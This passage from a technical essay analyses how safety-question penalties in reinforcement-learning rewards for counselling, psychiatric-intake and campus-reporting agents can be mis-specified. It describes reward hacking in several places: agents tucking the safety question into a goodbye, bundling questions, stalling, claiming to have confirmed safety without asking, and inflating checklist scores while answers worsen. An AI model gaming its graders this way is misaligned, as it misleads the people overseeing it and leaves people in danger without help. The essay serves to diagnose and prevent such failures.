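On these assumptions, the base model's 96.9% corresponds to c ≈ 0.71 and the trained agent's 60.6% to c ≈ 0.91, so the agent went from missing about 29% of topics to missing about 9%. These estimates are rough because real topics are not independent and some checklist items concern treatment, but they show that the agent could cover most topics most of the time and still fail most interviews. By the same calculation, an organisation's agent with a ten-question protocol would need to ask each question about 99.9% of the time to complete 99% of conversations without an omission.

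Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that the safety penalties made the agent prioritize acute risk even when the rest of its questioning was incomplete. The evidence for this is weak. The base model missed red flags in only 10.9% of adversarial cases, so it was already exploring most of them before training. The relative fall in missed red flags was only slightly larger than the fall in incomplete intakes, and when counted by topic, general questioning improved more. The number of cases with missed red flags fell from 28 to 16 (p = 0.04, not corrected for multiple comparisons).

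Asking also did not guarantee the right response. The trained agent underestimated the urgency in 33 adversarial cases but missed a red flag in 16, so in at least 17 cases it failed to send a patient to urgent care even though the grader had not recorded a missed red flag. Schmidgall and colleagues say that the failures typically involved skilful concealment, such as a mention of access to lethal means inside a routine medical story. In some of these cases, the agent may have misinterpreted an answer, which a penalty for missing questions would not address.

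Errors of commission fell more than errors of omission, and the size of the penalty does not explain the difference. Inventing facts and missing a red flag each carried a penalty of 2.0, yet the rate of invented facts fell by 93% and the rate of missed red flags by 43%. A plausible reason is that an agent can avoid inventing facts by saying less, but to avoid an omission it has to work out what is missing from each conversation. The contrast is somewhat smaller than it looks in the table, because scores on an all-or-nothing checklist improve slowly. By the rough estimate above, omissions per topic fell by about 70%.

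### Why the interviewer still stopped early

Unlike on the campus line, this agent could usually ask an extra question without a length penalty, because that penalty begins only at 30 turns. The trained agent's test interviews had a median of 16 turns, and three quarters ended by turn 20. In those interviews, it could have asked ten more questions before the length penalty applied and avoided the 1.5 penalty for an omission, so the length penalty cannot explain most of the omissions.

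In a related project, Liévin and colleagues trained a general medical agent with a similar penalty for exceeding 30 turns, and its interviews consistently ran up to the limit. This kind of reward therefore need not produce short interviews, although the project started from a different model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the contrast doesn't identify the cause of the difference. They also found that prompting a model with selected example conversations did not match the results of training.

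One possible cause is that interviews in the same GRPO group often receive the same missed-question penalty. If the base model misses at least one question in 96.9% of training interviews, as it did in the test, and the eight interviews in a group are independent, only about 22% of groups contain an interview with no missed questions. In the other groups, the penalty has no effect. An agent that improves from four missing topics to one still receives the full 1.5 penalty, so only the clinical score can reward that improvement.

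A second possibility is that the agent didn't recognise that anything was missing. A protocol gives an agent the exact question in advance, but the interviewer had to infer that a manic patient's asthma medicine mattered, which requires knowledge that a larger penalty would not provide.

Missed questions are the main remaining failure. In the intake test, where only the largest penalty counted, the average penalty fell from 1.80 to 0.94 points. Interviews with a missed question contribute at least 0.606 × 1.5 ≈ 0.91 of that 0.94.

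The study also shows why the timing of a question matters. Schmidgall and colleagues illustrate their training with two interviews of the same patient. In one, the agent raises a sensitive subject too soon, the patient denies any problem, and the agent misses the crisis. In the other, the agent builds some trust first, and the patient reveals the danger. A coverage rate would count the question as asked in both interviews. Similarly, the developer with the steroids reveals his chest pressure only after the interviewer has acknowledged his frustration and explained the medical reason for asking.

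### Tests with psychiatrists

The automated results depend on a simulated patient and a language model grader. To check them, Schmidgall and colleagues had 32 psychiatrists play the patients in 60 cases. For each case, the same psychiatrist talked to both models at least 48 hours apart, in random order and without knowing which was which. Another 15 psychiatrists graded the transcripts.

The graders gave the trained agent the higher overall score in 46 of the 60 pairs (76.7%). It averaged 3.04 out of 5 for clinical skills, just above the mark for "satisfactory", compared with 2.32 for the base model. The largest gains were in taking the medical history and asking about symptoms elsewhere in the body, where questions matter most. The graders judged the recommended treatment comprehensive and appropriate in 46.7% of the trained agent's interviews, compared with 26.7% of the base model's. The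 training therefore carried over to conversations with people.

The extra questions do not seem to have annoyed the people playing the patients. They rated the trained agent as more empathic than the base model and credited it with 82.0% of the items on a checklist of good communication, compared with 65.2% for the base model.

The trained agent's interviews with human partners were very long. With no turn limit, they took a median of 60 turns, and one took 165. The base model took a median of 8 and never more than 17. With simulated patients, the trained agent needed a median of only 16 turns on the same 60 cases. The two settings also used different interfaces, so Schmidgall and colleagues can't say how much of the difference came from the human partners.

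The study also doesn't show whether real patients would stay that long. The psychiatrists were paid to play a role, whereas a patient or a frightened student can close the window. If 4% left at every turn, as the campus example assumed for a single question, fewer than one in ten would remain after 60 turns. The psychiatrists may also have been able to guess from the length which model they were talking to. Still, the graders' scores did not rise significantly with the number of extra turns (a correlation of 0.18), so the graders were probably not just rewarding length.

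The training effect, relative to the variation between cases, was about three times as large with a simulated patient and an automated grader as with psychiatrists in both roles (2.11 against 0.71 standard deviations). The simulations were also poor at predicting which cases would improve.

The trained agent's gain in the intake test was also smaller under a different automated judge. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines clinical quality with penalties, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the trained agent 0.564 and the base model 0.294, a gap of 0.270. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna scored them 0.443 and 0.278, a gap of 0.165. GPT-5.6-Luna may be stricter, or the agent may have learned behaviour that Gemini scores more highly than other judges do. Schmidgall and colleagues publish only overall scores from the second judge, so the fall from 96.9% to 60.6% still depends on Gemini's assessment of the transcripts.

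None of these tests isolates the effect of the missed-question penalty. The trained agent differs from the base model in everything the training involved, including the simulated patients and the clinical score. Schmidgall and colleagues did not train a version with the penalty set to zero instead of 1.5 and the rest of the reward unchanged, which would have let them measure how much of the fall from 96.9% to 60.6% came from the penalty. They conclude that the remaining failures call for safeguards outside the learned policy.

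### A counsellor with ten strategies

*Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* presents CoPoLLM, a counselling system designed to recognise and correct distorted thinking, such as the belief that one failed exam ruins a whole life. Three experts labelled 2,499 Chinese-language counselling dialogues with the type of distortion, its intensity, and the level of risk. Any sign of self-harm put a message in the high-risk category.

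The system learns in two stages. In the first, a small network chooses one of ten strategies for each message: offering empathy, crisis intervention, or one of eight techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. The network estimates the total future reward of each strategy and normally chooses the one with the highest estimate. In the second stage, GPT-4o writes replies that follow the chosen strategies, people review them, and the designers fine-tune a language model on the reviewed replies. The safety reward acts on the choice of strategy and affects the final model's wording only through these example replies.

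The agent receives +4.0 for choosing crisis intervention in response to a high-risk message and −1.0 for choosing anything else. It receives −2.0 for using crisis intervention when there is no risk. For other messages, the best technique for the distortion receives +1.8, an acceptable alternative +0.2, and a mismatch −0.5, with adjustments for intensity. A language model also scores whether the person's thinking improves.

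For a high-risk message, the reward gap of 5.0 between the safe choice and the others is what matters, and most of that gap comes from the bonus.

### The limit proof and the finite result

CoPoLLM's designers prove that a large enough penalty can bring the probability of the safe choice as close to 1 as they like. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward after choosing strategy a for message s. The proof assumes that the agent picks strategies at random with probabilities

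π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

where the sum covers all ten strategies b. The temperature τ sets how strongly the agent favours high values. This has the same form as the earlier formula for a reference policy, with τ in place of β and every strategy equally likely at the start.

Suppose the message is high-risk, and a penalty P applies to each of the nine unsafe strategies. The safe strategy's advantage over strategy j is then

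Q(s, safe) − Q(s, j) = P + Bⱼ

Bⱼ collects the other rewards, present and future. The designers assume that these rewards are bounded, that τ is fixed, and that P changes nothing except the immediate reward for an unsafe choice. Bⱼ therefore stays within fixed limits however large P becomes. Dividing the top and bottom of the first formula by exp(Q(s, safe)/τ) gives

π(safe | s) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−(P + Bⱼ)/τ))

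The sum now has nine terms, one for each unsafe strategy. As P grows, every term shrinks towards zero, so the probability of the safe strategy approaches 1.

Under ideal conditions, with τ = 1 and every Bⱼ equal to zero, the agent chooses the safe strategy 10% of the time when the penalty P is 0, 94.3% when it is 5 and 99.96% when it is 10.

The trained network did less well. It chose crisis intervention for 80.7% of 938 high-risk samples and raised a false alarm on 3.05% of normal samples. The designers mention two reasons for the shortfall: real penalties are finite, and the agent sometimes explores by picking a strategy at random.

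Exploration probably accounts for about half of the high-risk samples in which the agent did not choose crisis intervention. The network gave crisis intervention the highest value in 90.8% of the high-risk samples, but the agent was still choosing at random 10% of the time by the end of training. If the test included those random choices, we would expect crisis intervention in about 83% of samples, close to the reported 80.7%. Turning exploration off would then raise the rate to about 91%.

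In the remaining 9.2%, the network gave some other strategy a value at least as high. The finite penalty alone doesn't explain these errors, because an agent that always takes the highest-valued strategy will choose the safe one every time if the penalty is large enough and its estimates are accurate. Either the gap of 5.0 was too small for some messages, or the network estimated the strategies' values badly for them. A larger penalty would fix the first problem but not necessarily the second.

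The errors are more surprising because the network's input included the experts' risk label along with the message, so it did not have to detect the danger. A rule that chose crisis intervention whenever the label was "high" would have got all 938 samples right with no false alarms. The network had probably also seen some of the samples before, since the dialogues set aside for testing contain only 1,199 labelled segments across all levels of risk.

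The designers also report that 96.36% of the crisis interventions were justified, and argue that such precision would spare human supervisors false alarms. This figure depends on the mix of messages, and matches a test with equal numbers of high-risk and normal samples. If only 5% of messages were high-risk, the same error rates would make about 58% of the interventions justified. On the campus line, asking "Are you safe right now?" unnecessarily does little harm, but an unnecessary referral to an emergency room is more serious.

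### Removing the safety reward

The most useful experiment in the counselling study removes one part of the reward at a time and repeats the training. It then tests the final language model, which has to judge risk from the conversation without the experts' label. The missed-detection rate is the share of high-risk samples that the model places in a lower category. GPT-4o rates the quality of the replies from 1 to 5.

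| Version, built on Qwen3-8B | Missed high-risk samples | Strategy effectiveness | Safety and risk management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 0.31 | 3.55 | 4.02 |
| No safety reward | 0.64 | 3.71 | 3.61 |
| No reward for matching the strategy to the distortion | 0.46 | 2.96 | 3.57 |
| No reward for improvement in the person's thinking | 0.34 | 3.70 | 4.30 |

Without the safety reward, the model missed about twice as many high-risk samples, a larger increase than removing any other component caused. The published rates are consistent with a test set of 59 high-risk samples, which would mean the number missed rose from 18 to 38. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test samples, but the study reports only one figure for each version and doesn't show how much results vary across repeated training runs.

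Qwen3-8B missed 44% of high-risk samples before this training, and it missed more after training with the rest of the reward but no safety term. This suggests that the safety reward both prevented the harm from the other training and reduced the miss rate below its starting point. In the campus calculation, training without a penalty also lowered the coverage rate.

It is less clear how the safety reward improved detection, because every version of the language model learned its risk categories from the same expert labels and only the example replies differed. Perhaps a model that learns to answer suicidal messages with ordinary therapy techniques also becomes worse at recognising them as dangerous, but the experiment doesn't test this.

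The small rise in strategy effectiveness, from 3.55 to 3.71, is weak evidence that improving safety made the rest of the counselling somewhat worse. Removing the reward for improved thinking raised the same rating to 3.70 and also raised the rating for risk management. Differences this small may reflect variation between training runs or bias in GPT-4o's ratings.

Results also varied widely between language models. Trained with the full reward, Llama 3.1 missed 20% of high-risk samples, Qwen3 missed 31% and Qwen2.5 missed 41%. GPT-4o mini, without this training, also missed 41%. A reward tested on one model may therefore not work equally well on another.

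### Recognising danger and asking about it

CoPoLLM's tests measure whether the system recognises risk and chooses the right strategy, but not how often it asks a particular question. In one published example, a person says the pain feels endless and they have started thinking about suicide. CoPoLLM asks, "Do you have thoughts of harming yourself right now?" and refers them to a hotline or an emergency room. The untrained Qwen3-8B asks what thoughts they usually have when they feel pain. The example is encouraging, but a reply that gave only the hotline number could also count as crisis intervention.

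The system also responds to danger that the person has already expressed, which resembles a requirement of the form "ask if X", where X is visible in the message. Rewarding an agent for reacting to the word "suicide" does not reward it for asking about suicide when the person hasn't mentioned it, which the campus protocol would require.

Neither agent reached full coverage. In the study by Li and colleagues, the untrained model that asked every time had a prompt that left it no choice about whether to ask. The psychiatric interviewer had to decide what to ask, when the patient was ready to answer, and when it had asked enough.

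## How a penalty can be mis-specified

The counselling agent and the psychiatric interviewer both improved when trained with rewards that included safety penalties, but both still failed often. An agent can fail because training has not yet found the behaviour that earns the most reward. It can also fail because that behaviour is not what the organisation wanted, in which case further training won't help.

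A penalty for omissions has a size, a condition for applying it, a detector that checks whether the agent asked, and a target, which is the result the organisation wants. A designer can get any of these wrong, and the table gives an example of each error on the campus line.

| Error | Example | What the designer would notice | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong size | An omission costs 0.5 and asking costs 0.9 | Coverage stays low although many training groups contain the question | Work out what trades the numbers imply and ask whether the organisation would accept them |
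| Wrong condition | The penalty applies even after the reporter has written "I'm home now" | The agent asks about things the person has already said, or asks at a bad moment | State when the requirement applies, and train on conversations where it doesn't |
| Wrong detector | The detector looks for the word "safe", and the agent writes "Stay safe!" | Coverage rises according to the detector but not according to people who read the transcripts | Make the detector quote the question and the reply, and compare it with a second detector |
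| Wrong target | The reporter answers "no, he's outside the door" and the agent says goodbye | Coverage is high, but the agent does the same thing whatever the answer | Penalize the wrong response to the answer too |

### The trade that a number implies

Few people can say how many points an agent should lose for an omission. People find it easier to say which of two outcomes is better, or how much risk they would accept. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, use such judgments to check rewards. They reviewed 19 publications on training self-driving cars and examined ten of them in detail.

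In their simplest test, Knox and colleagues compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would choose the parked car. Of the nine reward functions for which they could do the calculation, seven scored the crash higher.

The indifference test adds a successful trip and asks how much risk of a crash the numbers tolerate. Call the crash A, the parked car B and the successful trip C, and let G be the total reward for each. At some probability p of success, driving and staying parked score the same:

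G(B) = p·G(C) + (1 − p)·G(A)

Suppose that a parked car earns 0, a successful 10 km trip earns 10, and a crash halfway costs 90. Then p is 0.9. Under this reward, a car that crashes on one trip in ten is as good as a parked one, and it has a collision every 95 km (nine full trips and one half trip). By the same method, Knox and colleagues found that none of the nine published rewards required safer driving than that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as they estimate such drivers do. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where crashes matter less.)

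On the campus line, the safe default is to finish the report without asking, which earns 7.5 − λ. If the agent asks, it earns 7 when the reporter stays and about −2 when the reporter leaves. The two options are equal when

7.5 − λ = 7p − 2(1 − p), so p = (9.5 − λ)/9

With λ = 2, asking is the better choice only if the reporter has at least an 83% chance of staying to complete the report. The threshold is 50% with λ = 5 and 10% with λ = 8.6. The organisation can discuss these percentages without knowing reinforcement learning. If it wants the agent to ask even when the reporter has only a 50% chance of staying, λ has to be at least 5.

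We can also use λ to calculate how many points finding someone in danger is worth. Suppose that 2% of reporters are in danger and that the question would reveal it. If λ = 2, an agent that asks in 50 conversations avoids 100 points of penalties and finds one such person, so finding that person is worth 100 points, or ten complete reports. If the organisation thinks finding one person in danger matters more than ten reports about stolen bicycles, the penalty is too small, even if it happens to produce good coverage.

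One objection to the indifference test is that a heavy crash penalty may teach a bad driver never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves. A campus designer could also raise λ gradually, so that the agent doesn't neglect its reports while it is still learning when to ask.

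Most designers seem to choose reward values by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until the trained car behaved acceptably. A value chosen this way may suit only the algorithm and length of training the designer used. The coverage a given λ produces also depends on how often the reference policy asks, so an organisation that replaces its language model may need a new λ even if its view of the trade-off hasn't changed.

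### Acting when the risk is uncertain

The indifference test also applies to CoPoLLM, the counselling system in *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions*. Crisis intervention earns +4.0 when the person is at high risk and −2.0 when there is no risk, against −1.0 and +1.8 for the best ordinary technique. If the chance of high risk is p, crisis intervention has the higher expected reward when

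4p − 2(1 − p) > −p + 1.8(1 − p)

This simplifies to 8.8p > 3.8, so p has to exceed about 43%. An agent that estimated a 40% chance that someone was suicidal would earn more reward by continuing with ordinary therapy.

The threshold also depends on how severe the distorted thinking is, because the best technique earns 1.2 more when the distortion is severe and 0.8 less when it is mild. The threshold is therefore 50% for severe cases and 37.5% for mild ones. This seems backwards, because the agent needs to be more certain of danger when the person is thinking less clearly.

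These thresholds are not published, but they follow from CoPoLLM's listed rewards if we assume every message is either high-risk or free of risk, and ignore later rewards and the score for improved thinking. They had little effect on the published results because the network received the experts' risk label during training, so p was always 0 or 1. They would matter to anyone who reused the reward values for an agent that has to judge the risk itself.

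Bringing the threshold down to 10% by raising the penalty alone would take a penalty of about 30 for a missed crisis, instead of 1. A cheaper repair is to let the agent ask. Suppose that asking about suicide costs 0.5, that the person answers honestly, and that the agent then picks the right strategy. The expected reward is

4p + 1.8(1 − p) − 0.5

Asking about risk beats ordinary therapy when p is above 10% and beats immediate crisis intervention when p is below about 87%, so it is the best choice between those values. CoPoLLM's ten strategies don't include a plain question about risk, which an agent would not need if it already had the right label.

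### Penalties that hide one another

The penalty written in a reward can differ in size from the penalty the agent receives. In the psychiatric reward of Schmidgall and colleagues, missing a red flag (2.0), missing a critical question (1.5) and underestimating urgency (1.5) belong to one group, in which only the largest penalty counts. Avoiding double counting is reasonable, and Knox and colleagues also list overlapping terms as a warning sign. But the formula implies side effects that Schmidgall and colleagues do not discuss.

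An interview that ends with a missed red flag loses 2.0 whether or not the agent asked the critical questions, so once the agent has lost its chance to find the red flag, asking the remaining questions does not reduce this group's penalty. The reverse case is probably more common. An interview with a missed question already loses 1.5, so missing a red flag as well adds only 0.5, and underestimating the urgency adds nothing. The untrained model missed at least one critical question in nearly every intake test. If the same was true of the training interviews that carried these penalties, the 2.0 penalty for missing a red flag would usually have added only 0.5.

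The agent receives the same penalty for missing one topic out of ten as for missing all ten, so the length penalty can also make it worthwhile to stop early. Suppose an interview with a guarded patient has taken 29 turns and ten topics remain. Asking about all of them takes the interview to turn 39, where the length penalty is 0.91. The agent avoids the 1.5 penalty for incomplete coverage only if it covers every topic, so continuing is worthwhile only if it has at least a 61% chance of doing so. If it has a 91% chance of covering each topic, its chance of covering all ten is 39%. On the penalties alone it should stop at once, although it would probably cover about nine of the ten if it continued.

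The clinical score softens these effects because it gives some credit for a partial history. It would still be better to penalize missed red flags separately and to make the other penalty depend on the number of missing topics. A penalty of 1.5 times the missing share would reward every extra question, but covering the last missing topic out of ten would reduce the penalty by only 0.15. A designer who cares about completeness could set the penalty at 1.0 times the missing share, plus 0.5 if anything is missing. Covering the last topic would then reduce the penalty by 0.6, and covering each of the others would reduce it by 0.1.

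### Asking at the wrong moment

A penalty that applies to every conversation is simple, but it can make the agent ask questions that make no sense, and people notice. When a student writes that she is home with the door locked, the agent still loses 2 points if it doesn't ask whether she is safe, so it asks. She may conclude that nobody is reading her messages. Someone reporting a bicycle stolen last week might find the question puzzling or even alarming.

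The penalty also gives the agent a reason to ask early, because if it waits, the reporter may leave before it asks and the agent incurs the penalty. But a reporter who is asked too soon may deny any problem, as the simulated psychiatric patient did, and the organisation is then falsely reassured.

A narrower condition, such as "ask only when an attacker may still be nearby", has the same problem as the Nashville snake bite, because an agent that never asks where the attacker went never triggers the requirement. In training, the designer can avoid this by checking the condition against the simulated reporter's case file instead of the transcript.

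### Always warning and always staying silent

An agent can do well by warning everybody if its reward penalizes only silence, or by saying nothing if the reward penalizes only false alarms. *PReMind* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tries to rule out both strategies. Its assistant receives a photograph and a request, and can look up stored facts about the people in the picture, such as a peanut allergy. Some photographs show an emergency and others show nothing dangerous.

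In an emergency, the reward rises by 0.06 for an adequate action that fits the scene. It falls by 0.03 for generic advice, by 0.08 for ignoring the hazard, and by a further 0.15 for harmful advice. The assistant therefore can't gain by keeping quiet. It can't gain by always warning either, because it loses points for unsupported warnings on safe requests. Failing to look up a fact the answer needs lowers the reward by 0.2, and an unnecessary lookup lowers it by 0.1. Oh and colleagues checked the reward against a list of such shortcuts, including silence, always advising an emergency call, telling everyone to stay still, and always declining to answer.

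A protocol designer could most easily forget to include safe requests. If every simulated reporter needs to be asked the safety question, an agent that always asks it will never lose a point for doing so. The training set needs some reporters who have already answered the question, along with a small penalty for asking them again.

These precautions worked only partly. In the first phase of training, the reward penalized one stock instruction, to roll an injured person onto their side without checking whether that was appropriate. The assistant started using a different one, to stay still. It gave this advice in 20.5% of the 337 emergencies where nothing in the scene called for it, compared with 1.8% before training. Some of these people needed to move, and in the 128 emergencies that required moving, the assistant advised staying still 16.4% of the time.

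Oh and colleagues then penalized stock phrases that did not fit the scene and made other changes, and the rate of unsupported advice fell to 6.8%. The assistant also gave the advice less often when the advice was right, in 65.9% of 41 such cases, down from 78.0%. After both phases, it still labelled safe requests as unsafe more often than the untrained model did.

### When the reward also charges for questions

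Agents can ask too many questions, so designers often have good reason to discourage them. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to work on software and research tasks when a simulated user's request left out important details. They sorted the model's questions by how much effort the user would need to answer them. A low-effort question can be answered from the full version of the request. A medium-effort question goes beyond what the full version contains, so the user thinks for a while and says "I don't know". A high-effort question requires the user to do some work, such as reading documentation.

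The reward function subtracted 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort question, and it added 0.05 if all the questions were low-effort. In a preliminary experiment, Sun and colleagues compared training with and without these terms.

| Reward | Questions per task | Good questions per task | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge and no bonus | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51% |
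| Charge only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Charge and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93% |

The penalty nearly eliminated unhelpful questions, as intended, but it also reduced the number of good questions by 70%. This may not matter for a programming task, since one good question can clear up the confusion. It matters more for a safety protocol, because the question the protocol requires usually doesn't help with the task.

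Under these rules, "Are you safe right now?" would probably count as medium-effort, since no description of a software problem contains the answer. Asking it would reduce the reward by 0.1 and might also forfeit the 0.05 bonus. An omission penalty would have to exceed 0.15 to outweigh both losses. Because the penalty for unnecessary questions counteracts the omission penalty, making it stricter could lower the coverage rate without anyone noticing if two people maintain the penalties separately.

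For some simulated users, no omission penalty would be large enough to favor asking the safety question. One type of user dislikes all questions, so asking anything subtracts a further 1.0 from the reward. Training also limits the total reward to between 0 and 1, where 1 is a successful task. A successful task with the safety question would therefore earn 1 − 1 − 0.1, which the limit raises to 0. An omission can't score below 0 either, so even an enormous λ could only make asking and omitting score the same. Sun and colleagues did not design their reward for a safety question, and the problem appears only if someone adds one.

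The easiest remedy is to exempt the required question from the penalty once per conversation and penalize everything else as before. People may mind sensible questions less than designers fear. In a study with 33 programmers, the agent trained on the full reward asked at least one question in 98% of sessions, and participants judged the number of questions about right in 79% of cases. They did complain about generic questions and about an agent that went in circles when they couldn't supply a detail.

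### Satisfying the detector without asking properly

An agent can exploit a detector without understanding it, because training reinforces whatever wording happened to avoid the penalty. The agent tends to settle on the easiest wording that works. On the campus line, one easy option is to put the question in the last message: "Officers have your report. Are you safe right now? Goodbye." A detector that searches the transcript finds the required words, although the reporter had no chance to answer.

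Another option is to pack several questions into one message. *When and What to Ask* (2026) trains models to ask for missing information, and its reward uses the number of required items the latest message asks about. That suits a user with time to write a full reply, but a frightened reporter who receives four questions at once may answer only the first. A campus detector could ignore a safety question asked alongside others, much as the pharmacy method gives a smaller reward for two questions at once.

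Rewarding every question risks encouraging repetition. *Doctor-R1* (2025), which describes an agent for medical consultations, warns that an agent might collect reward by asking repetitive questions that are technically safe. Its reward system scores eight aspects of each consultation and relies mainly on a hierarchy of vetoes, which caps the reward of an agent that is safe and kind but reasons poorly.

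An agent can also avoid a penalty for ending a conversation without asking the question by never ending it. On the campus line, this usually loses more reward than asking, because each turn subtracts 0.5 and asking lowers the expected reward by about 0.9. But for the reporter in hiding, asking lowers the expected reward by 3.5, as much as seven extra turns would. If the training software cuts conversations off after four more turns and doesn't count that as an ending, stalling loses less reward than asking. Applying the penalty at the cut-off too fixes this. *When and What to Ask* has a separate outcome, "still asking", for a model that has not answered by the last turn, and the psychiatric reward subtracts 0.5 if the agent never closes the interview. But the psychiatric length penalty stops growing after 40 turns, so the agent can continue an interview past that point without increasing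 it.

A language model is a more flexible detector than a keyword search, but an agent can learn to exploit it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a model that increasingly claimed to meet the grading criteria even when the derivation or explanation they required was missing. The dialogue equivalent would be an agent that says "I have confirmed that you are safe" without having asked. By step 600 of training, all eight responses received full marks in 41.2% of groups, so the scores could not distinguish between them. To correct the scores, the researchers had a judge quote the text that supported each criterion. They removed the credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or asked for an answer without giving one.

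For a safety question, the detector should quote the agent's question and the person's next message. If there is no next message, the designer has to determine whether the person left or the agent closed the conversation first. It should count as an omission only if the agent closed the conversation first.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a subtler failure in medical consultations, where training raised checklist scores while the answers got worse. In one answer, the advice to seek emergency care first appeared two thousand characters in. Another, to a parent whose baby had a fever, ran to more than 10,000 characters and failed both criteria physicians had written for it. If a checklist only requires that an answer include a referral, the answer gets full marks even when the referral comes so late that a parent may never reach it. A user may also never reach a safety question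 at the end of a long message.

### An answer that changes nothing

A penalty can reward the wrong behavior even when its detector makes no errors. The protocol requires the agent to ask "Are you safe right now?" so that people who say no can get help, but the penalty depends only on whether the agent asked. An agent that asks the question, reads "no", and just thanks the reporter for the information avoids the whole penalty. Knox and colleagues list missing outcomes as one of their warning signs, because a reward that leaves out an outcome is the same whether or not that outcome occurs.

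The campus reward is even higher when the agent ignores the answer, because getting help to the reporter might take two more turns, which would lose it a point. In the psychiatric tests, too, the trained agent failed to send some patients to urgent care even though the grader had recorded no missed red flags.

A second penalty can cover this case by deducting, say, 5 points if the agent ends a conversation with a reporter in danger without alerting anyone. The designer should again use the simulated reporter's case file to determine whether the reporter is in danger. If the penalty applied only after the reporter had admitted to being in danger, the agent could avoid it by asking a leading question such as "You're safe now, right?"

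This penalty also requires enough simulated reporters who are in danger. If 2% of them are in danger and each GRPO group starts from one reporter, 98% of the groups can't teach the agent how to respond to a "no". The designer would have to include a far higher share of people in danger during training than actually contact the campus line, while keeping enough safe ones that the agent doesn't send officers to everybody.

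### Tests before training

A designer can find many of these errors without training a model by writing a few conversations by hand and calculating their rewards. The table uses the campus reward with λ = 2 and a detector that accepts the safety question anywhere in the transcript. Every conversation in the table produces a complete report.

| What the scripted agent does | Turns | Reward |
|---|---|---|
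| Never asks | 5 | 5.5 |
| Asks, reads "yes" and closes | 6 | 7.0 |
| Adds the question to its goodbye | 5 | 7.5 |
| Puts all its questions in one message | 3 | 8.5 |
| Asks, reads "no" and closes | 6 | 7.0 |
| Asks, reads "no" and gets help | 8 | 6.0 |

With the penalty, the agent that never asks scores lower than the one that asks properly, but asking in the goodbye or in a bundle of questions scores higher than asking properly, and ignoring a "no" scores higher than responding to it. If the detector required a separate question and a turn for the reply, the score for the goodbye would drop to 5.5 and the score for the bundle to 6.5. A penalty of 5 for abandoning someone in danger would reduce the score in the fifth row to 2.0.

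Oh and colleagues similarly tested their scoring rules on fixed policies, such as always looking up stored facts or always declining to answer. They also gave their graders altered answers, including empty ones, lists of keywords, harmful advice after long padding, and instructions to the grader about what mark to give. On controlled answers like these, their language-model judge agreed with the reference labels in 155 of 160 cases about emergency advice and was stricter than the label in the other five. Because the reference labels also came from a model, this check shows that the judge followed the instructions but doesn't establish that the advice was medically sound.

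Adding one deliberate flaw to a good answer gives a sharper test of a reward. Before any training, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added a needless medical test to answers. The ordinary checklist reward rose by 0.3 when it should have fallen, while the paper's proposed reward fell by 5.8. For the campus line, a designer could take a good transcript and repeat the safety question, move it to the goodbye, or insert it after the reporter has already answered it. Each change should lower the reward.

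### Tests on held-out conversations

After training, the designer needs to test the agent on conversations that weren't used to choose λ or write the detector's instructions, because the agent may have found a shortcut that nobody thought to script. When something looks odd, Knox and colleagues suggest editing the transcript as little as possible to remove the odd behaviour, then scoring both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. If the edited version scores higher, the reward is right on that point, and the training is more likely at fault.

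The detector from training should not be the only judge of the result. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same model family as the training reward detected the decline but underestimated it. On nearly half of the physicians' criteria, it passed answers that an unrelated model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, failed. Before training, this happened on only about a quarter. A gap that widens during training is a sign that the agent is learning the detector's weaknesses. The psychiatric agent's advantage also shrank under a judge from another company. For a campus line, people could read a few hundred transcripts and mark whether the agent asked, whether the reporter had already answered, and whether the reporter had a chance to reply.

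The most direct test for a wrong target is to change only the user's answer to the safety question. The designer copies a conversation up to that question, continues one copy with "yes" and the other with "no, he's still here", and checks that the agent responds properly to each. Oh and colleagues compared 290 pairs of cases that shared a photograph but differed in the stored fact that should have determined the advice. Their trained assistant handled both cases correctly in 12.8% of pairs, and the untrained model in 2.8%. When the trained assistant failed on cases that combined a hazard with a personal fact, it had usually looked up the stored facts, then left the relevant one out of its advice or handled the hazard badly.

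## Protocols in a reward compared with protocols written as rules

The campus line's requirement is a single sentence, so the university could put it in the agent's prompt or enforce it with ordinary software instead of expressing it as a reward. Neither option needs training, and both fail in different conversations than a penalty does.

### One requirement in three forms

In the prompt, the requirement is an instruction to the language model:

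"Before you close any conversation, ask 'Are you safe right now?' and wait for the reply."

An action gate is software that sits between the agent and the "close" command. Unlike a reward gate, it works during live conversations. Whenever the agent tries to close, the software runs a check:

If the agent has asked the question and the reporter has had a turn to reply, close the conversation.

Otherwise, send "Are you safe right now?" and keep the conversation open.

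The training penalty is the familiar formula, here with λ = 2:

r′ = r − 2 if the conversation ends without the question, and r′ = r otherwise

The table follows three reporters through each form.

| Reporter | Sentence in the prompt | Action gate | Training penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches a fight from a window and reports it | The agent probably asks, but nothing stops it from closing if it forgets | If the agent forgets, the software sends the question | The agent asks if training has made asking likely enough |
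| Writes "I ran home, I'm in my room and the door's locked" | The agent asks anyway or decides that it needn't | The software sends the question anyway | The agent asks anyway, unless its training included reporters like this one |
| Writes "in bathroom. hes in the hall. cant talk" | The agent may adapt the question or repeat it word for word | Nothing happens until the agent tries to close | The agent learns not to ask |

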